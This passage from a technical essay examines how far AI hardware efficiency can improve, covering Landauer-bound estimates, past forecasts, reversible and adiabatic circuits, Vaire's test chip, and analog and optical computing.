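Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on how far AI could speed up its own development, estimates a much higher limit. It uses the figure of about 200-fold for conventional chips, but the higher limit applies to any computer that isn't reversible. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it discards 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for some intermediate results. At the Landauer bound, a joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits, enough for 3 × 10^19 operations. Forethought assumes current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

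Ho and colleagues' ceiling, converted to 8 bits by the square rule, is 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 25,000 times lower. Two differences explain nearly all of this gap. In their midpoint estimates, an 8-bit operation takes 1,200 switches instead of 10 erasures, and each switch uses about 125 times the Landauer bound.

A conventional multiplier erases far more than ten bits per operation, because its gates overwrite hundreds of intermediate bits. To erase only ten, it would have to undo nearly all of its internal steps, as a reversible computer does. It would also have to recover almost all of its signal energy, because a signal of only kT ln 2 would be too weak to distinguish from thermal noise. Forethought's figure therefore describes a machine that is reversible within each operation but not between them.

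It isn't a strict limit for such machines either, because a program doesn't need to discard its inputs after every operation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations. A machine that undid all its intermediate steps and erased only the two input matrices at the end would erase 16 million bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per operation. Forethought calls its number a rough estimate and notes that reversible computers could exceed it. The estimate is useful for showing how far conventional chips are from the Landauer bound, but not for forecasting what they could achieve.

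### How earlier forecasts fared

Predictions of these limits go back several decades, and Frank's are among the easiest to check because he has repeated them. In a 2004 talk, *Reversible Computing*, Frank estimated that leakage would stop the energy of the smallest gates from falling below about 5 attojoules, a tenth of its value at the time. He expected the industry to reach that level in four to eight years. By his later figures, it did so in 2022, at least ten years later than he had predicted. In 2023 he again estimated that about a tenfold improvement remained.

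The limit moved because it depended on the transistors available at the time. FinFETs, which the 2004 talk listed as a possible remedy, reduced leakage and made smaller gates practical. Frank's 2023 limit depends more directly on thermal noise, so it should be harder to move, although the factor for circuit overheads could still change.

Frank's *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005) forecast that even an ideal special-purpose machine could do no more than about 10 billion 64-bit floating-point operations per second for each watt (10 GFLOP/s per watt). This was based on the roughly 1 femtojoule that a logic signal used at the time and the roughly 100,000 logic operations needed for each floating-point operation. His talk a year earlier had used 0.1 femtojoules for a typical signal, which gives 100 GFLOP/s per watt, so the estimate was uncertain by at least a factor of ten from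 the start.

Ho and colleagues cite the 2005 figure as a forecast that is hard to judge because it has no error range. It has held up reasonably well as an estimate for 2005 technology. Frontier achieved 52 GFLOP/s per watt in 2022, when the smallest gates used about a tenth as much energy as in 2004. The rates Wccftech lists for Rubin work out to 14 to 18 GFLOP/s per watt for general 64-bit arithmetic and 87 to 111 for 64-bit matrix multiplication.

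The timetable in the same paper was far too fast, because progress slowed much earlier than Frank expected. He thought that, at historical rates, efficiency could rise 100-fold by 2015 and another 100-fold by 2025, then stop because each bit would consist of a single electron. Efficiency would then have reached 100,000 GFLOP/s per watt, about a thousand times what Rubin achieves in 64-bit matrix multiplication. His estimate of the final limit was reasonable, since it is less than six times the ceiling of Ho and colleagues, which is about 18,000 GFLOP/s per watt by the square rule.

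Forecasts that leakage would consume more power than switching failed for a different reason. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometer features to about 10% at 100 nanometers. Had that trend continued, the two would have been equal at about 46 nanometers, a size the industry reached around 2008. The roadmaps of the early 2000s therefore predicted that leakage would dominate by the end of the decade. But a 2013 study found that most power still went into switching, and a 2014 paper on a chip for neural networks put leakage below 2%. Manufacturers had limited leakage by no longer lowering the threshold voltage, which ended Dennard scaling, and later by introducing FinFETs.

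Extrapolations of past improvement have also been too optimistic. In the early 2000s, Frank and Xie, in *Design & feasibility study for practical adiabatic logic*, extended the trend in the energy of the smallest gates and found that it would meet the Landauer bound in about 2035. They warned that a practical minimum might arrive much sooner, and it did. In 2022 a gate of 5 attojoules was still about 1,700 times above the bound. To reach the bound by 2035, efficiency would have to improve by nearly 80% a year, but the roadmap expects about 5%.

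The industry has also predicted the end of its progress too early. Global Sources' *Roadmap says CMOS ends 2024* reports on a white paper by engineers working on an early version of the IRDS. They expected the usual shrinking of transistors and wires to keep lowering the cost of chips only until about 2024. The headline overstated their view, since they also predicted continued gains from stacked chips and new devices. Shrinking has since become slower and more expensive, but imec now expects the gate pitch to shrink until 2030.

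None of these forecasts accounted for arithmetic with fewer bits. Frank's estimates were for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing usually needs. AI developers found that neural networks could work with 16 bits, then 8, and now often 4. Rubin performs about 1,000 times as many 4-bit (FP4) operations per joule as general 64-bit operations. No improvement in transistors over the past 20 years has raised efficiency by nearly as much.

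## Reversible computing: reusing the energy of each signal

The conventional ceiling applies to circuits that turn the energy of every signal into heat. A reversible computer would return most of that energy to its power supply and reuse it. Its signals could then stay far above the thermal noise while losing only a small part of their energy at each step. This requires logic that never erases information and circuits that move charge gradually.

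### Gates that run backward

The Toffoli gate is a reversible version of the AND gate. It has three inputs, a, b and c, and three outputs. It passes a and b through unchanged and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts as 0, the third output is a AND b. If c starts as 1, the third output is the opposite, a NAND b, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. The Toffoli gate swaps the combinations 110 and 111 and leaves the other six unchanged, so no two inputs give the same output, and a second Toffoli gate restores the original inputs.

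Such gates keep their inputs, so a long program would fill the memory with intermediate results. This was Landauer's objection in 1961. Bennett answered it in 1973 with a procedure that clears the intermediate results without erasing them:

1. The machine runs the program forward and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory, which is also a reversible step.
3. It runs the program backward, which returns the memory for intermediate results to its blank state.

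Only the input and the answer remain. The procedure takes twice as long as the original program, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) notes, and it needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results at once. In 1989 Bennett showed how to reduce the memory by spending more time. In the simplest version, the machine divides the program into segments. It runs segment 1, runs segment 2 and then undoes segment 1, which takes three runs and leaves only the starting state and the latest state. The machine can then treat the pair as one longer segment and repeat the process. Each doubling triples the work but adds only one saved state. A program of 1,024 segments would need 11 saved states instead of 1,024, but about 59,000 segment runs, 58 times as many as the original program. Other versions make a less extreme trade-off between time and memory. The overhead is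 smallest for short calculations with few intermediate results, which can use the 1973 method.

### Charging a circuit gradually

In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises steadily from zero to V over a time t instead of staying fixed. If t is much longer than RC, where R is the resistance of the transistor and C is the capacitance it charges, the capacitor's voltage follows just behind the supply's. A charge of CV flows in the time t, so the current is CV/t. A current I produces heat in a resistance R at a rate of I²R, so the total loss is

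E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

A ramp lasting 10RC therefore loses about 0.1CV², a fifth of the ½CV² lost in an abrupt transition. A ramp lasting 200RC loses 1% as much as an abrupt transition. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply with a similarly small loss.

This works only if the supply and the capacitor have the same voltage when the circuit connects them. For an output to discharge gradually, the supply must start at V if the output is a 1 and at zero if it is a 0. Some other signal must therefore still determine the output's value, so that the circuit can switch on the right path. If the circuit has already lost that information, it can only discharge the output abruptly.

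*RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software for designing adiabatic circuits, concludes that erasing a bit in such a circuit dissipates a full CV² rather than Landauer's bound of kT ln 2. For a transistor switch in an older 45-nanometer process, CV² is about 720,000 times the bound. Because the circuit can't recover its signal energy without reversible logic, reversible logic is useful long before Landauer's bound becomes a limit.

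### The resonator

An ordinary power supply delivers a fixed voltage and can't reuse returned charge. A reversible chip instead uses a resonator, usually a coil connected to the capacitance of the circuit. Energy moves back and forth between the coil's magnetic field and the charge on the circuit, so an external source only has to replace the losses.

A simple resonator produces a sine wave, but the logic needs flat intervals when one stage holds its output steady while the next stage ramps. The ideal waveform is a trapezoid, with sloping sides and a flat top and bottom. Frank and his coworkers at Sandia National Laboratories designed a resonator that approximates this shape by adding sine waves at odd multiples of the basic frequency. Sandia reports that it had a quality factor of about 3,000 in simulations with a simple load. A resonator with that quality factor loses about 0.2% of its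 stored energy per cycle.

Energy lost in the resonator matters as much as energy lost in the logic. Thornton's energy figures leave out generating and distributing the clock signal, and Thornton warns that an inefficient generator can waste all the energy the logic saves. Researchers at MIT built working reversible chips in the 1990s, but the extra components and longer circuit paths used up some of the savings (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*).

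### Speed, area and leakage

Reversible chips are slow partly because each ramp is slow and partly because each cycle contains several. S2LAL, a circuit style that Frank invented, avoids all abrupt transitions, so leakage sets its minimum loss. Sandia National Laboratories' *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2022) conjectures that any circuit style without abrupt transitions needs at least eight transition times per clock cycle. With ramps of 200RC, a cycle would then take at least 1,600RC. If RC is 5 picoseconds, a plausible value for a loaded gate in a modern chip, the clock would run at 125 megahertz at most, about a fifteenth of the H100's clock speed.

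Most adiabatic circuits also send every signal on two wires carrying opposite values, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. S2LAL uses four wires per signal. Simpler styles can save transistors, but two of the eight styles Thornton compares lose about a tenth of CV² per cycle no matter how slowly the voltage ramps. Their transistors stop conducting before the charge has fully returned.

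A less obvious drawback is that adiabatic circuits charge and discharge every logic node in each cycle, even if its value stays the same, which makes two transitions per cycle. In a conventional arithmetic unit working on random data, a node changes value in about half the cycles. If capacitance and voltage are equal, the adiabatic circuit must reduce the loss per transition fourfold just to match the conventional circuit's energy loss. If only a tenth of the conventional circuit's nodes change in each cycle, the adiabatic circuit needs a 20-fold reduction.

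Slowing the clock eventually stops helping because the transistors leak throughout each ramp. The ramp loss falls as 1/t, while the leakage loss grows with t, and the total is lowest when the two are equal. If R_off is the resistance of a transistor that is off, this happens at t = C × √(R × R_off). The greatest possible improvement over an abrupt transition is then

¼ × √(R_off/R).

A transistor that conducts a million times better when on than when off would allow at most a 250-fold improvement, with ramps lasting 1,000RC. This figure includes only leakage during the ramps, so the real limit is somewhat lower. Better transistors would raise the limit, so it isn't fundamental, but it grows only with the square root of the ratio of on to off conductance.

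### More hardware for less heat

The energy lost per operation is proportional to the clock speed, so halving the speed halves the loss. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Twice as many chips running at half the speed can therefore do the original amount of work with half the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that half the clock speed means a quarter of the energy, but that figure applies to power.

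This trade is most valuable when a machine can't get rid of its heat fast enough. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) worked out how the speed of the largest possible computers grows with their size. Suppose a machine has volume V and outer surface A, and each square meter of that surface can carry away only a limited amount of heat per second. Internal cooling pipes don't remove this limit, because the heat still has to cross the outer surface.

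In a conventional machine, each operation releases a fixed amount of heat, so the total speed can grow only in proportion to A. Beyond a certain size, additional processors in the interior would have to stay switched off. In a reversible machine, the number of processors grows with V, and the power of each is proportional to the square of its clock speed f. The total heat, V × f², must stay proportional to A, so f has to fall as √(A/V). The total speed, V × f, then grows as

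√(A × V).

If the machine doubles in every dimension, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. A conventional machine becomes 4 times as fast and a reversible one about 5.7 times. The reversible machine's speed advantage grows with the square root of its width, so a machine 100 times as wide has 10 times the advantage.

Frank proposed this scaling, and Earley later showed that it is the best possible for both classical and quantum machines that operate above absolute zero. Different rules apply only at extreme sizes, for instance when the machine is so heavy that it might collapse into a black hole.

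The scaling law gives no constants for a particular chip, so it can't show how large a machine must be before reversible logic becomes worthwhile in practice. It also assumes a compact machine. If a data center expands by adding buildings of the same height, its surface area and volume increase together, and the performance of both types of computer grows at the same rate. The law is more relevant to stacked chips, where heat from the inner layers is already a problem. However, it ignores leakage, which increases with every added processor.

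### Matrix multiplication and training

Neural networks suit reversible logic better than most programs do. Their main operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. If the machine keeps both numbers, it can undo this step by subtracting the product. It must also undo the intermediate steps inside the multiplier, but that calculation is short enough for Bennett's 1973 method.

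Rounding loses information, but the coarse number formats used in AI reduce the need for it. Without scaling factors, the product of two numbers in NVIDIA's 4-bit format is a multiple of 0.25 between -36 and 36. The sum of 1,000 such products fits exactly into 19 bits, so the machine has to round only the final result. In a network with layers 10,000 numbers wide, each result comes from about 20,000 operations, so erasing a 16-bit result would discard less than a thousandth of a bit per operation.

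Training adds other irreversible steps, especially updating the weights. But a training step performs about six operations per weight for every word fragment in a batch of perhaps a million. Even if each update erased 100 bits per weight, that would add only about 0.00002 erased bits per operation. So erasure is not a serious obstacle to reversible training if designers limit it to the boundaries between large blocks of arithmetic.

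Memory is a greater problem. Arithmetic uses about a fifth of the energy in an H100 running at its peak rate, so adiabatic arithmetic alone could save no more than that. Adiabatic circuits could also drive the wires within the chip and much of the control logic. Even if all these parts used no energy, reading data from ordinary DRAM would still limit the gain to about fivefold.

AI computations can run in parallel on many slow processors, so Vaire was aiming at something like a graphics processor, its chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, told Kahn. But spreading a model over more chips increases the data traffic between them. Each training step also depends on earlier ones, so at some point more chips can't make up for a slower clock.

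There is little direct evidence on AI arithmetic. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, simulated a multiplier with "Bennett clocking", in which the clock switches the stages on one after another, then off in reverse order. This undoes the intermediate results without reversible gates, but the multiplier can't start the next problem until this sequence has finished. In 2023 Frank still listed a matrix multiplier for AI as future work. Thornton expects adiabatic circuits to handle repetitive arithmetic in accelerators while conventional logic handles control.

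### Vaire's test chip

The best hardware evidence comes from Ice River, a test chip that Vaire designed and had made in a 22-nanometer CMOS process. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the company tested it in August 2025. According to Frank, who now works at Vaire, it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonator on the same piece of silicon.

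Vaire reports its results as a recovery factor, which its paper *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy supplied to the logic in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1, and a factor of 2 means the chip recovers half the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data frequency of 500 megahertz. These are savings of about 44% and 29%. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

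The capacitor array does no computing, so its losses arise in the resonator and connections. It lost 56% of its energy per cycle, while the adder lost 71%. If the two loads were similar, about four-fifths of the adder's loss came from the power supply rather than the logic, so a better resonator would help more than better logic gates.

The meaning of the 29% depends on the baseline. Science News compares Ice River with "a regular chip performing the same computation". But Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Vaire compared the resonator with a standard square-wave driver, which would mean that both drove the same reversible circuit. The second account is probably right, because it matches Vaire's definition of the recovery factor.

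That comparison shows that the resonator recovers energy, but not that the chip uses less energy than an ordinary adder. If Ice River's adder charges every node in each cycle, like the circuits Thornton describes, an ordinary adder working on random data could use about a quarter of the energy of the square-wave version. Ice River would then use nearly three times as much energy as the ordinary adder, and a reversible adder would need a recovery factor above 4 to use less.

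Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimized. Vaire did not design this logic to win such a comparison, but the second chip was supposed to be competitive in performance, power and area.

Vaire made the measurements itself, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a check of them, although Kahn reported in May 2025 that test kits were on their way to academic groups and potential customers. There seem to be no published measurements from a later chip. In 2026 Vaire's website listed interviews, articles and an award for Earley, but no new results. Peddie described the company's silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

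### The 4,000-fold projection

Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional silicon, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. Earley has said such a gain is possible "in principle" over 10 to 15 years. This is a company projection, about 2,800 times the measured factor of 1.41.

Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) traces the number to Frank's research at Sandia. In a preliminary 2023 analysis, Frank and Alexander Edwards calculated that an adiabatic circuit with future transistors could lose as little as 0.1 attojoules per switch, or 24 kT. The improvement depends heavily on which conventional circuit they compare it with.

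| Conventional circuit | Energy per switch | Adiabatic advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 transistors at normal voltage | about 490 aJ | 4,951-fold |
| End-of-roadmap transistors at normal voltage | 240 aJ | about 2,400-fold |
| The same at 0.245 volts, like the adiabatic circuit | 40 aJ | 405-fold |
| The same at their own most efficient voltage | 9.8 aJ | about 100-fold |

The last row is the fairest measure of what adiabatic switching contributes, because a designer who accepts a slow clock can also lower the voltage of a conventional chip. Frank and Edwards found that this alone cuts energy use by a factor of about 25. But the conventional circuit in that row would have signals well within the range where thermal noise causes problems. Noise could also be a problem for the adiabatic circuit, whose channels would store about 27 kT, less than the 40 kT that Frank had earlier given as a minimum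 for the smallest gates.

These gains apply to single switches at very low power, about 0.01 watts per chip. At 0.1 attojoules per switch, such a chip could make 10^17 switches per second. An H100 makes about 1.5 × 10^19 per second if a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, so matching it would take about 150 of these chips. The analysis also leaves out leakage through the gates' insulation and the extra circuits that reversible logic needs.

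Slow ramps alone are unlikely to give a 4,000-fold gain. By the leakage formula, the transistors would have to conduct about 260 million times better when on than when off. At 60 millivolts per decade, that takes a gate voltage of at least 0.5 volts. The best ramp would last 16,000RC. With eight ramps per cycle and an RC of 5 picoseconds, the clock would run at 1.6 megahertz, more than a thousand times slower than the H100's.

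The resonator would also have to lose almost no energy. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy crisis* (2025) reports that Vaire expects a future resonator with vibrating mechanical parts to recover 99.97% of the energy. By Vaire's definition, that would limit the recovery factor to about 3,300, even if the logic lost no energy.

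### Shaping the ramp

A better waveform could save some energy without a slower clock. Łysoń (2026), in *Przez dekady godziliśmy się na gorące komputery*, describes an experiment at Stanford University and the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory. The researchers applied a rising voltage to a liquid crystal, whose molecules turn when the voltage passes a critical value. They measured the current and watched the molecules through a polarizing microscope to calculate the energy loss precisely. The best waveform found by an automatic search raised the voltage quickly at first, slowly near the critical value and quickly again afterward. It lost about a third as much energy as a voltage that rose at a constant rate.

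The result probably won't carry over fully to transistors. For a capacitor charged through a constant resistance, a steady current already gives the lowest loss for a given duration, and a straight voltage ramp comes very close. Shaping the ramp helped the liquid crystal so much because the crystal's response changes sharply as the voltage rises or falls. A transistor's resistance also varies with voltage, so shaping could still help somewhat. The researchers plan to test the method on ferroelectric devices, which are closer to real memory.

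### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits avoid resistance almost entirely. The most developed adiabatic superconducting design, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, stores a bit as the direction of a current in a tiny superconducting loop. The loop contains Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers that a superconducting current can cross. An alternating current gradually changes the loop's energy landscape from one valley to two, and a weak input signal determines which valley the loop settles in. Thornton notes that these circuits have better open design software than adiabatic CMOS.

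A group at Yokohama National University built a small processor of this kind and reported that each junction used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switching operation at 4.2 K. Refrigeration would raise this to about 0.1 attojoules with an ideal refrigerator, and probably to between 0.5 and 1.5 attojoules with a real one. These figures are per junction, and a logic gate needs several. A gate's total would still be far below the 100 attojoules of today's most efficient conventional gates, but no better than Ho and colleagues' midpoint estimate for the conventional ceiling, which is 0.36 attojoules per switch, including the wire. Superconducting memory is also much less dense than DRAM, which is a serious drawback for AI.

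Cooling could also help adiabatic CMOS, because cold transistors leak less. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) proposes superconducting coils for the circuits' resonators. With better coils and less leakage, such a circuit might lose a very small share of its signal energy. But at 4.2 K it would have to lose at least 70 times less energy than at room temperature to make up for the energy used by even an ideal refrigerator.

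### How to test Frank's claim

Frank argues that no fundamental limit on the efficiency of reversible computers is known. He called the technology "The Only Future for General Digital Computing" in the title of a 2021 talk. The physics mostly supports him, since the ramp loss has no minimum and leakage depends on the device. The main objection in principle is Norton's argument that every completed step must create entropy, though the entropy created per gate could be small if many gates share one clock.

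Engineers' doubts are more practical. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow and that making up for this with more chips raises the cost. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still sees a challenge ahead.

A useful test would be to measure the energy per operation of a complete chip, including its resonator, at many clock speeds. If Frank is right, the energy should fall in proportion to the speed as the clock slows, until leakage dominates. If it levels off well before then, the circuit has losses that slower ramps can't remove. The published Ice River figures cover only one speed.

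A second test is whether a reversible chip with a reversible clock can beat a conventional chip at the same computation. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described this test to Kahn. Both chips should use the same manufacturing process and deliver the same number of operations per second, and the conventional chip should run at its best voltage. For AI, the computation should be a matrix multiplication that includes reading the data from memory.

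A chip that passed both tests would also have to be priced close to a conventional one. An H100 cost about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years. At that ratio, even a reversible system that used no electricity would be worth buying only if it cost less than about 10% more than a conventional system that did the same amount of computing.

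## Analog, optical and probabilistic hardware

Analog computers save energy by doing more with each signal, rather than by recovering energy as reversible circuits do. A digital multiplier represents each number on several wires and switches hundreds of transistors to multiply two numbers. In an analog computer, one voltage, current or light intensity represents the whole number, and a single component can do the multiplication. The saving is largest for low-precision arithmetic, because noise means that each additional bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy required.

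### Multiplying with resistors

The usual analog circuit for neural networks is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The resistor's conductance G, the inverse of its resistance, stores one weight of the network. The crossbar multiplies a list of inputs by the whole grid of weights in one step:

1. The chip applies each input number as a voltage V to one row.
2. By Ohm's law, a current of G × V flows through each resistor. This is the multiplication.
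3. The currents in each column flow into one shared wire, which adds them up.
4. A converter at the end of each column turns the total current into a digital number.

A grid with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications and about as many additions this way. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often use two resistors per weight and subtract one current from the other. The resistors are usually memory devices that keep their conductance without power, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from external memory.

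### Four times the energy for each bit

Suppose a voltage between zero and V on a capacitor C represents a number. Thermal noise typically shifts this voltage by √(kT/C). A number with b bits has 2^b possible values, so neighboring values are V/2^b apart. If that spacing has to be at least as large as the noise, then

CV² = kT × 4^b,

where CV² is the energy for charging and discharging the capacitor. Each additional bit halves the spacing, so the noise must also halve, which takes a capacitor four times as large. In a digital multiplier, by contrast, the energy grows only with the square of the number of bits.

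Resistors follow nearly the same rule. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the noise current in a resistance R as √(4kTΔf/R), where Δf is the bandwidth of the measurement. This works out to an energy of 2kT × 4^b per reading for b bits of precision. A slower reading has less noise, but the resistor then conducts for longer, so the energy for a given precision stays the same.

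A crossbar reads only the sum of many products, so the products could in principle share this energy. They can if the sum only needs b bits of precision relative to its largest possible value. But positive and negative products mostly cancel, so a typical sum of N products is about √N times smaller than the largest possible one. Keeping b bits of precision in a typical sum takes N times as much energy, which eliminates the saving. A reasonable estimate is therefore kT × 4^b per multiplication, although a network that tolerates noisier sums can use less.

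| Precision | Analog minimum | Digital at the conventional ceiling | NVIDIA Rubin at its peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 10^-18 J | 2 × 10^-16 J | 5–7 × 10^-14 J |
| 8 bits | 3 × 10^-16 J | 9 × 10^-16 J | 1.0–1.3 × 10^-13 J |
| 12 bits | 7 × 10^-14 J | 2 × 10^-15 J | none |
| 16 bits | 2 × 10^-11 J | 3 × 10^-15 J | 5–6 × 10^-13 J |

The third column applies the square rule to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Digital arithmetic at the ceiling would use less energy than the analog minimum above about 9 bits, and today's digital chips do so above about 13. Both crossovers depend on how much noise is acceptable. If the noise must be no larger than the rounding error of a b-bit number, the analog minimum is 12 times higher and both crossovers are about two bits lower.

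Real analog circuits are far above this minimum. In the simulated design of *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026), the thermal noise from the switches is 40 microvolts, while one step of the converter is 4.8 millivolts, 120 times as much. If thermal noise were the only constraint, the capacitors could be about 14,000 times smaller. But capacitors that small would be hard to make equal, and interference would disturb them more easily.

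Analog circuits also benefit less from smaller transistors. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) calculates that a 512-row array has a maximum signal-to-noise ratio, and that in one common type of array this maximum falls as transistors shrink. A designer can still use more energy where a network needs more precision. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes making the energy per multiplication programmable, and describes earlier systems that compute the most sensitive layers digitally.

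### From the array to the whole chip

The array in an analog chip is efficient, and most of the losses occur in the circuitry around it. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where analog-to-digital converters can use more energy and area than the analog computation. A good 8-bit converter uses very roughly a picojoule per reading. In a column of 512 weights, one reading covers about 1,000 operations, so the converter adds about 1 femtojoule to each. Even if the array used no energy, this would limit the chip to about 10^15 operations per joule, slightly below the conventional ceiling for 8-bit digital arithmetic.

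Larger arrays would spread the energy of each reading over more operations. Passing results from layer to layer in analog form would avoid most readings, but errors would then accumulate. Part of the error comes from the resistors, which differ from one another and are hard to set precisely. Ulmann and colleagues say that an owner therefore can't simply copy a network's weights from one chip to another. Each chip needs some training of its own, and may need more later because the resistors' conductances drift.

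Published measurements show how much these overheads matter. *MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a chip that stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how crystalline it is. The paper also compiles results for rival chips, including IBM's Hermes and an object-tracking chip called Falcon.

| Chip | Task | Precision | 10^12 operations per joule |
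|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes (2023) | classifying small photographs, about 93% correct | 4-bit weights, 8-bit inputs | 9.8 |
| MEGATRON (2026) | small language model, accuracy only simulated | 4-bit weights, 8-bit inputs | 57.5, or 18.9 for one vector at a time |
| Falcon (2025) | tracking objects | 1 bit in the array, 8 bits in part of the digital circuit | 750 for the array, 16 for the whole system |

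Falcon's efficiency falls by a factor of 46 from the array to the system, partly because its digital half has higher precision. MEGATRON's best figure is three to four times Rubin's FP4 efficiency, even though MEGATRON uses a 28-nanometer process that is many generations older. But Rubin's figure includes the power of its large external memory, and MEGATRON holds only 2 million weights. MEGATRON's speed and efficiency also imply that it draws 46 milliwatts, while Nadalini and colleagues list 68 milliwatts for the analog unit. At 68 milliwatts, its peak efficiency would be 39 × 10^12 operations per joule.

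Nadalini and colleagues calculate that MEGATRON is almost six times as efficient as a digital chip that computes inside its memory, after converting both to 1-bit operations. That figure uses the digital chip's 1-bit mode. In its 4-bit mode, the digital chip does 77 × 10^12 operations per joule, and the same conversion then makes MEGATRON only 1.5 times as efficient. The digital chip benefits from a newer, 18-nanometer process, but it also computes exactly.

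Other recent chips are in the same range. A chip from SK hynix, TetraMem and the University of Southern California that uses memristors (resistors that remember their setting) achieved 21.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, according to Sina's *65nm做AI芯片能效远超A100！SK海力士这次玩大了* (2026). In *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, Shilov (2026) called the efficiency promising but wrote that the team had not demonstrated the chip's full potential. TetraMem is aiming for 50 to 80 × 10^12 operations per joule with its next chip, according to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026). The American company EnCharge is aiming for 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or 24 × 10^12 per joule, according to Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026).

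### Large models and training

All of these chips are for small devices. The potential saving is larger in data centers, because moving a language model's data takes about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). But an analog chip avoids that movement only if all the weights fit in its arrays. MEGATRON stores 1.52 million weights per square millimeter. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 820 chips of 800 square millimeters each. Seven H100s could hold the same model in memory at 4 bits per weight.

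Some of the work also has to stay digital. When a language model compares each new word with earlier ones, both sets of numbers change, so neither can be stored in an array as fixed weights. Nadalini and colleagues modeled a larger version of MEGATRON running one layer of a language model with 135 million weights. During prompt processing, the analog unit did the fixed-weight steps about 60 times as fast as the chip's digital cores, but the whole layer ran only about 2.5 times as fast. During text generation, the analog unit cut energy use by a factor of about 10, mainly because the digital version had to fetch its weights from external memory.

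Training is harder, partly because it changes the weights constantly, and each change takes energy and wears out the device. The standard training method, backpropagation, also sends error signals backward through the network to work out how much to change each weight. Small mismatches between components distort those signals, and correcting the distortion digitally requires converters between each layer and the next.

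Ulmann and colleagues describe equilibrium propagation, a training method better suited to analog circuits. The circuit first settles into a stable state for a given input. A weak push then moves its outputs toward the correct answer, and the circuit settles again. The change in each weight depends only on the voltages across its own resistor in the two states. Because the same circuit produces both states, its imperfections do less harm. But the method still has to rewrite the weights, and nobody has shown that it can train anything close to a leading language model.

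### Multiplying with light

Optical hardware can also multiply and add. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) describes a design in which one beam carries the inputs as a series of pulses and another carries the weights. The beams interfere at a pair of detectors, and the difference between their currents is proportional to the product of each input and its weight. Charge from successive pulses accumulates, which adds the products.

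Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages n photons typically varies by √n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √n, and b bits of precision take about 4^b photons. An infrared photon with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers has 1.3 × 10^-19 joules of energy, or 31 kT. A 4-bit reading therefore needs about 3 × 10^-17 joules of light, an 8-bit reading 8 × 10^-15 joules, and a 12-bit reading 2 × 10^-12 joules. Each is about 31 times the electrical minimum for a single reading of the same precision. Special quantum states of light can reduce the random variation in the count, but ordinary lasers don't produce them.

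One reading can measure the sum of many products, as in a crossbar, and neural networks tolerate noise in these sums well. In the simulations of *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, a network with layers 100 numbers wide needed 5 to 10 photons per multiplication, and one with layers 1,000 wide needed 0.5 to 1. The wider network used 0.5 to 1 × 10^-19 joules of light per multiplication, thousands of times less than the energy of an operation at the conventional ceiling.

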